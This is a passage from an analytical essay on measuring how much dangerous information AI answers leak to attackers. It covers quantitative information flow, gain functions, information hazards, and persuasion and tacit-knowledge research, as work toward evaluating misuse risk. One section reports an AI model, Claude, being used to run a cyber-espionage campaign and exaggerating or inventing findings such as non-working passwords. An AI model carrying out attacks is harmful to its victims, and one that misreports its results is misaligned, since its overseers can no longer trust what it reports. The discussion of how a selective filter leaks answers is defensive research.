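Ranking two signals by mutual information can even put the less useful one first. Bertschinger and colleagues describe a decision-maker who faces one of two equally likely states and can either act or play safe. Acting gains 1 in the good state and loses 2 in the bad one, while playing safe yields 0. The decision-maker receives a signal about the state, with a separate error rate for each state. Bertschinger and colleagues drew lines of constant mutual information and lines of constant expected payoff across the possible error rates, and found that the two sets of lines cross. Changing the error rates can therefore reduce the number of bits the signal carries while raising the decision-maker's expected payoff.

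In an invented example with the same payoffs, the amateur must decide whether to start grinding a disc of glass that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. The amateur can use one of two tests, and grinds only the discs that pass.

| Test | Sound discs that pass | Flawed discs that pass | Mutual information (bits) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Lenient | 100% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.20 |

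The lenient test gives more information about the glass, but the strict test is more useful because it prevents the expensive mistake. In Bertschinger and colleagues' model, the decision-maker is imperfectly rational and sometimes picks the worse action. The result here doesn't depend on that assumption, since the strict test is also more useful to an amateur who always chooses correctly.

The result is compatible with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, who proved that adding noise to a signal can never help a rational person making a decision alone. The strict test isn't a noisy version of the lenient one, so his theorem doesn't rank them. Bertschinger and colleagues report that the economists Radner and Stiglitz rejected every single-number measure of information for a related reason: any such number puts all signals in one order, and that order will be wrong for some decisions.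 A measure can avoid this objection by including a gain function, a table of what each action is worth to the attacker in each state of the world.

A company trying to reduce leakage can add noise to the answers its model already gives. By Blackwell's theorem, this can't make them more useful to a rational attacker. Replacing them with different answers may make them more useful, even if mutual information falls. For example, a model that answered dangerous questions less often, but was never wrong when it did answer, could score lower on mutual information and still be more useful to someone who can't risk a mistake.

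### Knowing that it can be done

Sometimes the useful information is that something is possible. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) surveys ways that true information can cause harm. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's definitions. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known.

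Leakage measures are best suited to data hazards, where a tester can write down the secret and check how much of it has got out. An idea may take only a few bits to convey, and the attacker may never have given it a probability, as with the seventeenth route. Attention hazards are even harder to measure, because repeating a fact the attacker already believed scores zero, even if the reminder prompts the attacker to act. A defender could measure information about which known fact is worth pursuing, but would again have to choose that variable beforehand.

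The atomic bomb is the usual example of a dangerous idea. People often say that its main secret was that it worked, and that the United States revealed this by bombing Hiroshima in August 1945. Bostrom also treats the mere demonstration of such a weapon as hazardous information.

News that something is possible can help someone by changing their decision about whether to try it. Suppose a telescope mirror would be worth $1,000 to an amateur, an attempt costs $300, and the attempt is sure to succeed if amateurs can make such a mirror at all. Someone who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that they can expects to lose $50 by trying, and so doesn't try. News that a neighbour has made one carries two bits and turns that expected loss into a gain of $700. Someone who started at 50 per cent would have tried anyway, so the same news carries one bit and doesn't change the decision.

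Whether the saying is true of the bomb depends on which of these positions other governments were in, and the Soviet case counts partly against it. The Soviet Union had started a bomb project during the war, and its spies had reported on the American one, so Hiroshima was not its first sign that such a weapon might work. Stalin greatly expanded the project within weeks of the bombing. Proof that a bomb could work may have been one reason, but fear of a rival that now had one would explain the expansion just as well. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design that the spies had obtained, so detailed data mattered too. The saying is more convincing about why a government would pay for such a project than about how its engineers made it work.

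An AI could give the same kind of encouragement by telling a hesitant attacker that people with no special training have managed something similar. A leakage test made up of technical questions would miss this unless one of the questions was whether the project is feasible.

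## When does a limit on leaked bits limit an attacker's success?

Computer security researchers faced this question before language models existed, because ordinary programs leak information too. A login page that rejects a guess rules out one possible password, and the time a computer takes to encrypt a message can reveal part of the key. Preventing every leak is usually impractical, so researchers in a field called quantitative information flow try to measure leaks and tolerate the small ones.

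By 2009 most theories of quantitative information flow measured a leak by the mutual information between the secret and what the program reveals. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that this measure gives poor guarantees. In his view, the number of bits a theory assigns to a leak should help someone calculate a limit on the threat.

### Two leaky programs

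Smith's argument rests on two programs. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 0 to 65,535, with every value equally likely, so it holds 16 bits. The all-or-nothing program prints the secret if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise prints 1. The three-bit program always prints the secret's last three binary digits.

The all-or-nothing program reveals all 16 bits when the secret is a multiple of eight, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise the attacker learns only that the secret is not a multiple of eight, and gains log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. The average leak is 1/8 × 16 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 2.17 bits. The three-bit program always leaks 3 bits, so it is worse by mutual information.

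An attacker who gets one guess would prefer the all-or-nothing program, because its output gives a 0.125 chance of guessing right. The three-bit program leaves 8,192 equally likely numbers, so the chance is about 0.0001, roughly a thousand times smaller.

AI answers that carry the same number of bits on average can also give an attacker different chances of success. In the earlier example, an AI refuses three times in four and otherwise names the right one of sixteen routes. Its answers carry 1 bit on average, and so does a hint that always halves the list. With one attempt, an attacker who gets the hint has a 12.5 per cent chance of picking the right route. An attacker who asks the AI has a chance of about 30 per cent (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/16), since they can still guess after a refusal.

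A cap on mutual information does guarantee something. A classic result, Fano's inequality, sets a minimum on the chance that a guess is wrong. If the secret has N equally likely values and N is large, it implies roughly that

P(right guess) ≤ (leaked bits + 1) / log₂ N

For the three-bit program, the inequality gives a limit of 25 per cent, about 2,000 times the true figure. For the all-or-nothing program it gives 20 per cent, fairly close to the true figure of 12.5 per cent. Smith concludes from programs of this kind that nobody can tighten the inequality much in general. The guarantee is even weaker for short lists. On a question with four equally likely options, Smith's version gives no guarantee once one bit has leaked.

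### Measuring the guess

Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing right directly. Before the program runs, this is the probability of the likeliest value. Afterwards, it is the average of that highest probability over everything the program might print. Min-entropy leakage compares the two:

min-entropy leakage = log₂(chance of a right guess after / chance before)

This measure is therefore the logarithm of a risk ratio, where success means guessing the secret in one try. By this measure, the three-bit program still leaks 3 bits, but the all-or-nothing program now leaks 13. Anyone who knows the chance of success before the leak can use the measure to calculate the chance after it, which is impossible with mutual information.

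Min-entropy leakage misses useful information that doesn't change anyone's best guess. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a cancer test. One person in 125 has the disease, and the test flags 90 per cent of people who have it and 7 per cent of those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 to about 9 per cent. "No cancer" is still the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero, although any patient would want to know the result. An attacker might likewise act on a 9 per cent chance but not on a 0.8 per cent chance.

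### Gain functions

The remedy is to state what the attacker wants. Smith and three colleagues introduced gain functions to the study of leaks in 2012, and Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, summarise the approach. Write g(a, x) for the gain from action a when the truth is x. A rational attacker takes the action with the highest expected gain:

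V = max over actions a of Σ P(x) g(a, x)

The g-leakage is log₂(V after / V before), where V after is an average over the possible outputs. If a right guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. For the cancer test, Alvim and colleagues make a correct guess of "cancer" worth 124 times as much as a correct guess of "no cancer", which raises the leakage from zero to 0.87 bits.

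Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show how much the attacker's goal can matter. In their example, a database holds a random ten-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a faulty program picks one user at random and prints that user's name and password.

| What the attacker wants | Chance before | Chance after | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one password | 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| One particular user's password | 0.098% | 0.198% | 1.02 |
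| All 1,000 passwords | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ | 10 |

The same leak makes success certain for the attacker who wants any account and is of no practical use to the one who wants the whole database. Both rows still show 10 bits, because each attacker's chance of success rises by a factor of 1,024. For this reason, Alvim and colleagues also define an additive version of g-leakage, the expected gain after the leak minus the expected gain before it. It is 0.999 for the first attacker and practically zero for the second.

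They suggest, loosely, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large, so a rise in the attacker's chance of success from almost nothing to 30 per cent matters far more than a rise from 40 to 70 per cent. This is a sensible way to judge how well a system keeps a secret, but it is less convincing for judging misuse, because either rise means about three more successes in every ten attempts.

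Changing the goal can also reverse a ranking. To show this, Smith adds a program that always reveals all but the last three binary digits of the 16-bit secret. This thirteen-bit program leaves eight possibilities, so a single guess succeeds one time in eight, as it does after the all-or-nothing program. The last column of the table uses a gain function from Gaboardi and Stoughton's lecture slides, *Quantitative Information Flow*, in which a right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess −1, and declining to guess 0.

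| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Chance with one guess | Chance with three guesses | Expected gain if wrong guesses cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 2.17 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Three-bit | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Thirteen-bit | 13 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 |

If the attacker gets three guesses, the thirteen-bit program is three times as useful as the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess carries a heavy penalty, the thirteen-bit program is useless, because any guess is wrong seven times in eight and the attacker does better not to guess. The all-or-nothing program still helps, because the attacker can tell from its output whether it has revealed the secret. That difference may well matter to people planning a serious crime.

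Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, conclude that no single measure suits every situation. They also prove that any continuous, convex measure of a secret's vulnerability is the expected gain of some attacker, so choosing such a measure means assuming a particular kind of attacker. Shannon's entropy suits an attacker, rare in practice, who can ask yes-or-no questions about any group of possible secrets, always gets a truthful reply, and wants to ask as few questions as possible.

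### Why one yes-or-no reply can at most double success

A defender seldom knows the attacker's goal, so the most useful result in this field is a limit that holds for a very wide range of goals. A reply with only two possible values, such as yes and no, can at most double the attacker's expected gain.

To prove this, let V be the expected gain from the attacker's best action before the reply. Any action's expected gain is a sum over possible outcomes, each of which belongs to either the cases where the reply would be yes or the cases where it would be no. If no outcome has a negative gain, the yes cases contribute at most the whole sum, which is at most V. This holds for whichever action the attacker takes after a yes. The no cases also contribute at most V, so the attacker's expected gain with the reply is at most 2V.

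The same argument works for n possible replies:

V after = Σ_r max_a Σ_x P(x) P(r|x) g(a, x) ≤ Σ_r max_a Σ_x P(x) g(a, x) = n × V before

where r is the reply. The inequality holds because P(r|x), the probability of the reply given the truth, is never more than 1. A reply with four possible values can therefore multiply the expected gain by at most four, and one with 2ᵇ values by at most 2ᵇ. The limit applies to any prior belief and to any number of attempts, provided that the attacker has the same number before and after. It depends on how many different replies are possible, whereas a cap on mutual information limits only the average number of bits.

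A yes-or-no question about the sixteen routes to a telescope mirror can reach the limit in more than one way. Asking whether the right route is among the first eight yields 1 bit and raises the amateur's chance of picking it from 1/16 to 1/8. Asking whether it is route 7 yields only 0.34 bits on average but also raises the chance to 1/8, because one time in sixteen the answer is yes, and otherwise the amateur guesses among the other fifteen. Four questions that each halve the remaining routes identify the right one for certain, while four questions about single routes raise the chance only to 5/16. Smith noted as a weakness of his own measure that it gives both kinds of question the same score, even though repeated questions of each kind have very different effects.

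Counting the possible replies gives no useful limit when a chatbot can write freely, because even a hundred-character reply has vastly more possible values than most attackers have options. The limit becomes useful when a system can only choose between a few replies, such as approving or rejecting a design. Such restrictions would also make an AI much less useful to honest people, a drawback that Glukhov and colleagues consider inevitable in any proper defence.

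A tighter version of the limit replaces n with the sum of each possible reply's highest probability under any state of the world. The AI that usually refuses has seventeen possible replies: sixteen names, each with a highest probability of 1/4, and a refusal, with a probability of 3/4. The sum is 4.75, and the amateur's chance of picking the right route rises by exactly that factor.

To use this version, a tester has to know how the replies would change if the truth were different. That is easy with a password program, because the tester can run it on other passwords. It can also be feasible when the secret is in text that someone has given to a language model. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, the adversary queries a public model beforehand to learn how secrets affect its replies. But the method that makes a weapon work is a fixed fact, and nobody can run the model in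 a world where a different method works. A tester can only estimate how the replies would change by using many different questions, as Glukhov and colleagues do when they average IIL over a test set, and such an average may miss the one question that matters.

### When good news makes someone try

The limit depends on two conditions: gains are never negative, and the attacker can take the same actions before and after the reply.

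Negative gains arise whenever an attempt involves some loss. Suppose someone values success at 10 and loses 1 by trying, and their plan has a 0.05 probability of being feasible and is sure to succeed if it is. The expected gain from trying is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so they don't try and gain nothing. If a reliable source first tells them whether the plan is feasible, they try only when it is, and then gain 9. Their expected gain with the reply is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, which is not a multiple of the zero they gain without it.

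The proof fails here because the cases where the reply would be yes are worth more than all the cases together. Before the reply, trying was worth 0.45 from the cases where the plan is feasible and −0.95 from those where it isn't. The reply lets the person avoid the losses. It conveys only 0.29 bits on average, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 0 to 5 per cent. (News of the atomic bomb may have persuaded some governments in the same way.)

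Adding 1 to every outcome makes all the gains non-negative. Not trying is then worth 1, success 10 and failure 0. The best expected gain rises from 1 to 1.45, well within the limit. But most of that total is what the person saves by not trying, so the limit does not usefully restrict the growth in attacks.

A defender can get a more useful limit by scoring success as 1 and anything else as 0, ignoring the attacker's costs, and starting from the best chance of success the attacker could have had without the reply. In this example that chance is 5 per cent, so a yes-or-no reply can't raise the chance of a successful attack above 10 per cent, however hesitant the person was. A fanatic who would have tried anyway succeeds 5 per cent of the time with or without the reply. The limit therefore works well for determined attackers, but for hesitant ones it only caps the chance of success, and that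 cap may be far above the chance that they would have attacked at all.

The other condition fails when an answer gives the attacker a new action, like the seventeenth route the amateur had never thought of. Such a route contributes nothing to the expected gain beforehand, so learning of it can raise the chance of success from zero. Coaching causes a related problem because it changes the value of an attempt, which the proof assumes is fixed.

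### Average and worst case

Suppose an attacker has four equally likely options, and an AI names the right one in one reply out of a hundred and otherwise refuses. Each answer gives the attacker 2 bits, so the average leakage is 0.02 bits per reply. The average chance of choosing correctly with a single guess rises from 25 to 25.75 per cent. Both the leakage and the increase are small on average, but one asker in a hundred learns the right option.

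An attacker can also ask repeatedly. If each request has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. A limit on the average leak per reply therefore gives little protection unless the company also limits how many replies one person can collect, which is difficult when people can open several accounts.

Min-entropy leakage is also an average. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) points out that a measure of average guessing can be low even when some outputs are very revealing, as long as they are rare. Where even rare disclosures are unacceptable, as with someone's medical data, it proposes a worst-case measure called maximal realizable leakage. This is the largest value of log₂(posterior/prior) over all replies and possible secrets, while mutual information is the average of the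 same quantity. For the AI that answers one time in a hundred, the worst case is 2 bits and the average is 0.02 bits.

Another advantage of the worst case is that it depends less on the attacker's goal. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) considers attackers whose gain depends on the probability they gave to the right answer. Under mild conditions, the formula for the worst case is the same for every such gain function.

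But worst-case measures can give harmless systems bad ratings. Smith makes this objection to an earlier measure, the number of guesses an attacker would still need after the most revealing output. If a password checker confirms a lucky guess, the attacker needs only that one guess, so the measure rates the checker as badly as a program that always prints the password. A rule that forbade confirming a lucky guess would make login pages impossible, even though the chance of guessing a 16-bit password on the first try is only one in 65,536.

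*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) offers a compromise by measuring the leakage of each output and treating it as a random variable. A company could then set limits on the distribution, for instance that no more than one reply in a thousand may leak over half a bit. This would rule out the AI that answers one time in a hundred and still allow the password checker. For dangerous knowledge, this seems more sensible than limiting the average, although confirming a rate of one in a thousand would take thousands of test replies.

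### Safer for every goal

One system is safer than another, whatever the attacker wants, when anyone could work out the safer system's output from the riskier system's output without knowing anything more about the secret. For example, a program that prints a person's country of birth is safer than one that prints the state or province, because anyone can work out the country from the state or province.

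Such processing never helps a rational attacker, by Blackwell's theorem, described earlier. Conversely, if no processing can turn the output of the supposedly riskier system into that of the supposedly safer one, then the safer one is more useful to an attacker for some prior belief and some goal. Smith's co-authors had only a conjecture and some special cases of this converse in 2012, and Chatzikokolakis and colleagues credit McIver and others with the full proof. No processing can turn the output of one of Smith's three programs into that of another, which is why their ranking changes with the goal.

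Bits are a better guide to an attacker's success than Smith's examples suggest, as long as the tester tries more than one prior. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues cite a theorem that if one program without randomness leaks no more than another under every possible prior, it is at least as safe whatever the attacker's goal. This holds whether leakage is measured as mutual information or min-entropy leakage. Smith compares the programs under a single prior, with all 65,536 numbers equally likely. If the attacker already knows that the secret is a multiple of eight, the all-or-nothing program leaks 13 bits and the three-bit program leaks none, so the ranking by bits reverses and correctly shows the all-or-nothing program as more dangerous.

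Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and for random systems, comparing min-entropy leakage under every prior is no longer enough. Still, a tester who measured leakage for questioners with very different starting beliefs would notice some dangers that they would miss by measuring it for only one.

For an AI company, the processing rule is most useful for judging filters. A filter that deletes parts of a reply, or blocks some replies at random, can't help any rational attacker. But a filter can help an attacker if it uses the forbidden answer to decide what to block. If a model has no information about which of the sixteen routes works and writes an equally plausible page about each, its pages leak nothing. If the company then adds a filter that blocks only the page about the working route, the filter removes the most dangerous page, but an attacker can ask about all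 sixteen routes and learn all four bits by seeing which request is blocked.

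## Do bits count the work that an AI answer saves?

Shannon's measure assumes that a reader already knows everything that follows from what they know. Public-key encryption shows how unrealistic this can be. Someone who wants to receive secret messages publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a private key for decrypting them. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two very large primes, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. A reader with unlimited computing power could therefore derive the private key from the public key, so revealing it to that reader conveys zero bits. A real eavesdropper could not factor the product in a lifetime, and learning the private key would let them read every message.

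Gain functions don't solve this problem, because they model a rational attacker who works out every probability correctly and without effort. Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal never helps relies on the same assumption. Real people benefit greatly from some kinds of processing, such as decrypting a message or deleting ninety irrelevant pages from a hundred-page reply. Even a filter that only removes text could therefore help a real attacker.

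In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett proposes a measure of work that is separate from information. An object's logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to produce it from a concise description. His example is the second million digits of pi, which are easy to specify but apparently slow to compute. A printed list of them conveys no bits to someone who knows what pi is, but it saves them the calculation. A random password may hold many bits but has almost no depth, because the quickest way to produce it is to copy it out. An AI answer can be valuable because it gives the user information they lack or because it saves them computation.

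In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett also defines the depth of one object relative to another. A private key is deep relative to its public key if factoring is as hard as people believe, and a good summary may be deep relative to the web pages behind it. The idea is useful, but it isn't a practical test for AI answers, because depth counts a computer's steps instead of a person's hours, and Bennett notes that nobody can prove a particular object shallow.

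### Facts that are already public

Suppose an amateur wants to make a telescope mirror, and the right route follows from three old magazine articles that are online but that the amateur hasn't read. An AI finds the articles, combines them and names the route. If the prior is what the amateur believed before the answer, the answer raises the probability of the right route from 1/16 to 1 and leaks four bits. If the prior instead includes everything that follows from what is on the internet, that probability was already 1 and the answer leaks nothing.

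Letting the questioner search the web before recording the prior is a sensible compromise, but the formula doesn't determine how long the search should last. The table uses invented search results and assumes that an unsuccessful search leaves all sixteen routes equally likely.

| Search before the prior is recorded | Chance that the search finds the route | Average leakage from the AI's answer (bits) | Increase in P(right route) |
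|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 | 94 points |
| One evening | 25% | 3 | 70 points |
| One month | 75% | 1 | 23 points |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 0 points |

The AI gives the same answer in every row, so the choice of prior determines the result. Uplift has the same problem, as the last column shows, but people who run a trial have to decide openly how long the comparison group may search.

Glukhov and colleagues try to avoid depending on one prior by limiting the worst average leakage over a collection of attacker priors, but someone still has to choose which attackers to include. One defence they propose returns the model's real answer with a probability equal to the permitted leakage divided by the worst-case leakage, and otherwise returns something harmless such as a blank. Suppose the limit is half a bit. If the collection includes the amateur who hasn't searched, the worst case is four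 bits and the AI may name the route only one time in eight. If it includes only people who have read the three articles, the AI may always name the route.

The most defensible prior is probably what a particular attacker would have found before giving up. A well-funded group might have found all three articles, while an impatient individual might have stopped after an evening. Researchers can't observe this for real attackers, and volunteers paid to keep searching may be a poor guide. Even with the right prior, bits don't measure time saved. If an attacker would certainly have found the route after a month, the answer provides zero bits but saves a month, which researchers could measure in a trial by recording time to completion.

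### Counting what a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change Shannon's measure to allow for a reader's limits. They start with a set V of the prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible answers, with or without a message. Its penalty is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. If H_V(Y) is the lowest penalty that any method in V can achieve without the message, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with it, the usable information in message X about answer Y is

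I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Usable information equals mutual information if V, the set of methods available to the reader, contains every possible method. If V contains only what a person can do by reading, an encrypted message has almost no usable information about its sender's plans, and decrypting it creates some. Computation can never create information in this way under Shannon's measure.

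Suppose an AI names the right one of the sixteen routes, but in technical jargon, and the best an amateur can do with the reply is pick the right route half the time. The lowest penalty falls from 4 bits to 2.95, so the reply holds 1.05 bits of usable information. The same reply in plain language holds 4 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the score for a single reply can be negative, as it can with IIL.

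Usable information can also cover public facts. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, describes a conditional version that treats some of what the reader already has as given. Under this version, the private key counts in full for someone who has the public key but can't factor it. An answer that combines public articles also counts if the reader has the articles but could not have combined them.

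But V only separates what a reader can do from what they can't. If a month of searching is within the amateur's ability, an answer that saves that month adds no usable bits, so the choice of V now determines the result, as the choice of prior did before. V also grows as tools improve. Once the amateur can paste jargon into a free chatbot and get a plain explanation, the jargon reply holds four usable bits too. A company that had relied on its answers being hard to understand would then lose that protection, even if its answers stayed the same.

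In practice, IIL is closer to usable information than to Shannon's measure, because it is calculated from a small language model's probabilities, which don't reflect everything that follows from the model's training data. So the scores Glukhov and colleagues report can include the benefit of collecting and explaining known facts. The encryption example is a strong objection to treating leakage as a property of the answer alone, but a weaker objection to their experiment.

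Estimating usable information for a person would be hard. With software, researchers can train one copy of a model to predict the answer from the message and another to predict it without the message, then compare their penalties. Xu and colleagues prove that this estimate becomes reliable with enough examples, as long as the methods in V aren't too complex. With people, researchers would have to ask for probabilities. Because people can't be optimised like a model, researchers could observe only how well they did, not the best they could have done. People also can't unread an answer, so researchers would need a separate group to measure what people could do without it after the same amount of work.

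The study could also need many examples. If no reader ever gives the true answer less than a 1/16 chance, then by Xu and colleagues' bound the study would need about 1,900 independent examples to guarantee an error below half a bit with 95 per cent confidence, before any allowance for the complexity of a human reader. The bound is cautious, so fewer might be enough, but the study would cost about as much as a randomised trial and would still measure only what readers believe.

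A newer proposal would be less suitable for measuring misuse uplift. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much reusable structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Their measure helps explain how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman by practising against itself without any human games. But it doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. An optics textbook could score highly, while a stolen password would score almost nothing because it is random.

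### What a shortcut is worth

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, account for the effort of computation in the value of information. They imagine a safe containing a number worth $1 million to whoever learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. The offer is worth nothing by the usual calculation, because those digits don't change the probability that any given number is in the safe. But they reduce the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. Someone with time to try that many can expect to gain about 95 cents without the digits and the full $1 million with them.

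Their definition compares procedures instead of single actions:

value = average payoff of the best procedure after the information − payoff of the best procedure before it

The payoff can also take into account the resources a procedure uses, such as running time. A gain function that allowed a million guesses could also handle the safe, because the combination is an ordinary random secret. Halpern and Pass's example of prime numbers is harder to express in bits. A person sees a number and earns 10 for correctly stating whether it is prime, loses 10 for a wrong answer, or earns 1 for passing. The number determines the answer, so a reader with unlimited computing power has nothing to learn. If primes and non-primes are equally likely and the person can't tell them apart, being told a fast, reliable test is worth nearly 9. If someone instead picks the number at random from all those below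 about a trillion, the test is worth little, because primes are so rare that answering "not prime" every time does almost as well.

Halpern and Pass make this work by letting people be unsure about mathematical facts, so that someone can give some probability to a prime number not being prime. Their approach can also lower the value assigned to information. If an informant will reveal a prize-winning number only to someone who first factors the product of two huge primes, the conversation is valuable to a person with unlimited computing power but nearly worthless to a real one.

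This comes closest to describing what an attacker gains from a shortcut, because it includes the goal, the deadline and the work, but it also needs the most data. A tester would have to list the procedures an attacker might follow, how much work each takes, and the attacker's beliefs about which would succeed. An uplift trial with the same goal and deadline would usually be easier to run, although it measures the procedures people actually choose, which may not be the best ones.

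### Answers that are the finished product

Someone who asks an AI for a working program can run it without reading it, so the reply may teach them nothing. It is also unclear which secret the bits would measure information about, since many different programs would do the job and a fairly short description may specify what they must all do.

Glukhov and colleagues' general definition allows for this by letting the forbidden reply be any text that contains a working program. For a language model, the prior is then the chance that it writes such a program unaided. A person's belief differs from their ability, so a tester would have to replace the belief with the person's chance of producing a working program. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The log ratio is log₂ 900, or 9.8 bits, but this is only the logarithm of a risk ratio, so the tester would have to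 measure uplift before calculating the bits.

Persuasive text is harder still, because the person who reads it isn't the attacker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

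| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. Without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

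In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they detected no effect on a new donation decision. A short-lived effect may still be enough for a fraudster who needs only one payment.

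Information seems to matter in persuasion. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and groups that made more claims were more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier large experiments also found factual detail more important than tailoring messages to the reader. But the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims. A measure of how far readers move toward a correct answer therefore misses part of the effect, and there may be no correct answer to whether a policy deserves support. The attacker also doesn't need to learn anything from the AI, which saves them the work of writing thousands of messages, or the cost of hiring canvassers, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour each.

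### Systems that act

When an AI carries out an attack itself, there may be no answer for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

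A leakage measure has little to count in this case. According to Anthropic, the group relied overwhelmingly on openly available tools, so the campaign doesn't seem to have depended on forbidden knowledge in Claude's answers. The secrets that mattered were the victims' passwords and documents. Claude didn't know them beforehand, so no test of its answers to dangerous questions could have found them. Such a system can also give an attacker actions they didn't have before, which violates one of the conditions for the limits based on counting replies.

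Several outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, complaining that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others check it. Some also questioned whether the AI had worked as independently as the company claimed. Anthropic reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time Claude saved.

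Even if the estimate is right, the AI's share of the work doesn't measure uplift. If people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, the same staff could in principle have attempted five to ten times as much, provided that the AI's work was as good as theirs and replaced it hour for hour. But this group was well resourced and may have been able to break into some of the same organisations without help, though Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now mount such attacks. Estimating the uplift would require knowing how many break-ins the same operators could have managed in the same period without Claude, which Anthropic doesn't report.

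## What does success require besides information?

An attacker who learns the right method from an AI must still get the materials and do the work. In the telescope-mirror example, knowing the right route raises the chance of success from 0.6 to only 10 per cent. Doubling the chance of grinding the glass properly, without knowing the route, raises overall success to only 1.25 per cent. But because the factors multiply, the same doubling takes an amateur who already knows the route from 10 to 20 per cent.

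The danger of a forbidden fact depends on what the attacker can already do. Sociologists and historians who study weapons programmes argue that practical ability is usually what is missing. The three main replies are that capable people can work out most of what they need from public sources, that kits and services replace skill, and that AI can now give the troubleshooting advice that used to require an experienced colleague.

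### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge, or skill that people can't fully put into words, comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) explains that Polanyi stressed this kind of knowledge because he feared state control of science, and no government could take possession of knowledge so personal.

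Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but physicists elsewhere often couldn't build one without help from one of the group's students. Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimenters of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built a working laser, and advice from someone who had only read about it wasn't enough. These contacts weren't assigned at random, however, so the well-connected laboratories may also have had better engineers.

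Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because the people who have it want to keep it secret or don't realise that it matters. In the early lasers, for example, one electrical lead had to be short. Some builders got this right by copying a working machine, without knowing that the lead's length mattered. Bodily tacit knowledge is skill such as balancing on a bicycle. Engineers may be able to write balancing rules that a machine can follow, but a person can't learn to ride by reading them. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part, as cyclists learn how to behave in a particular city's traffic.

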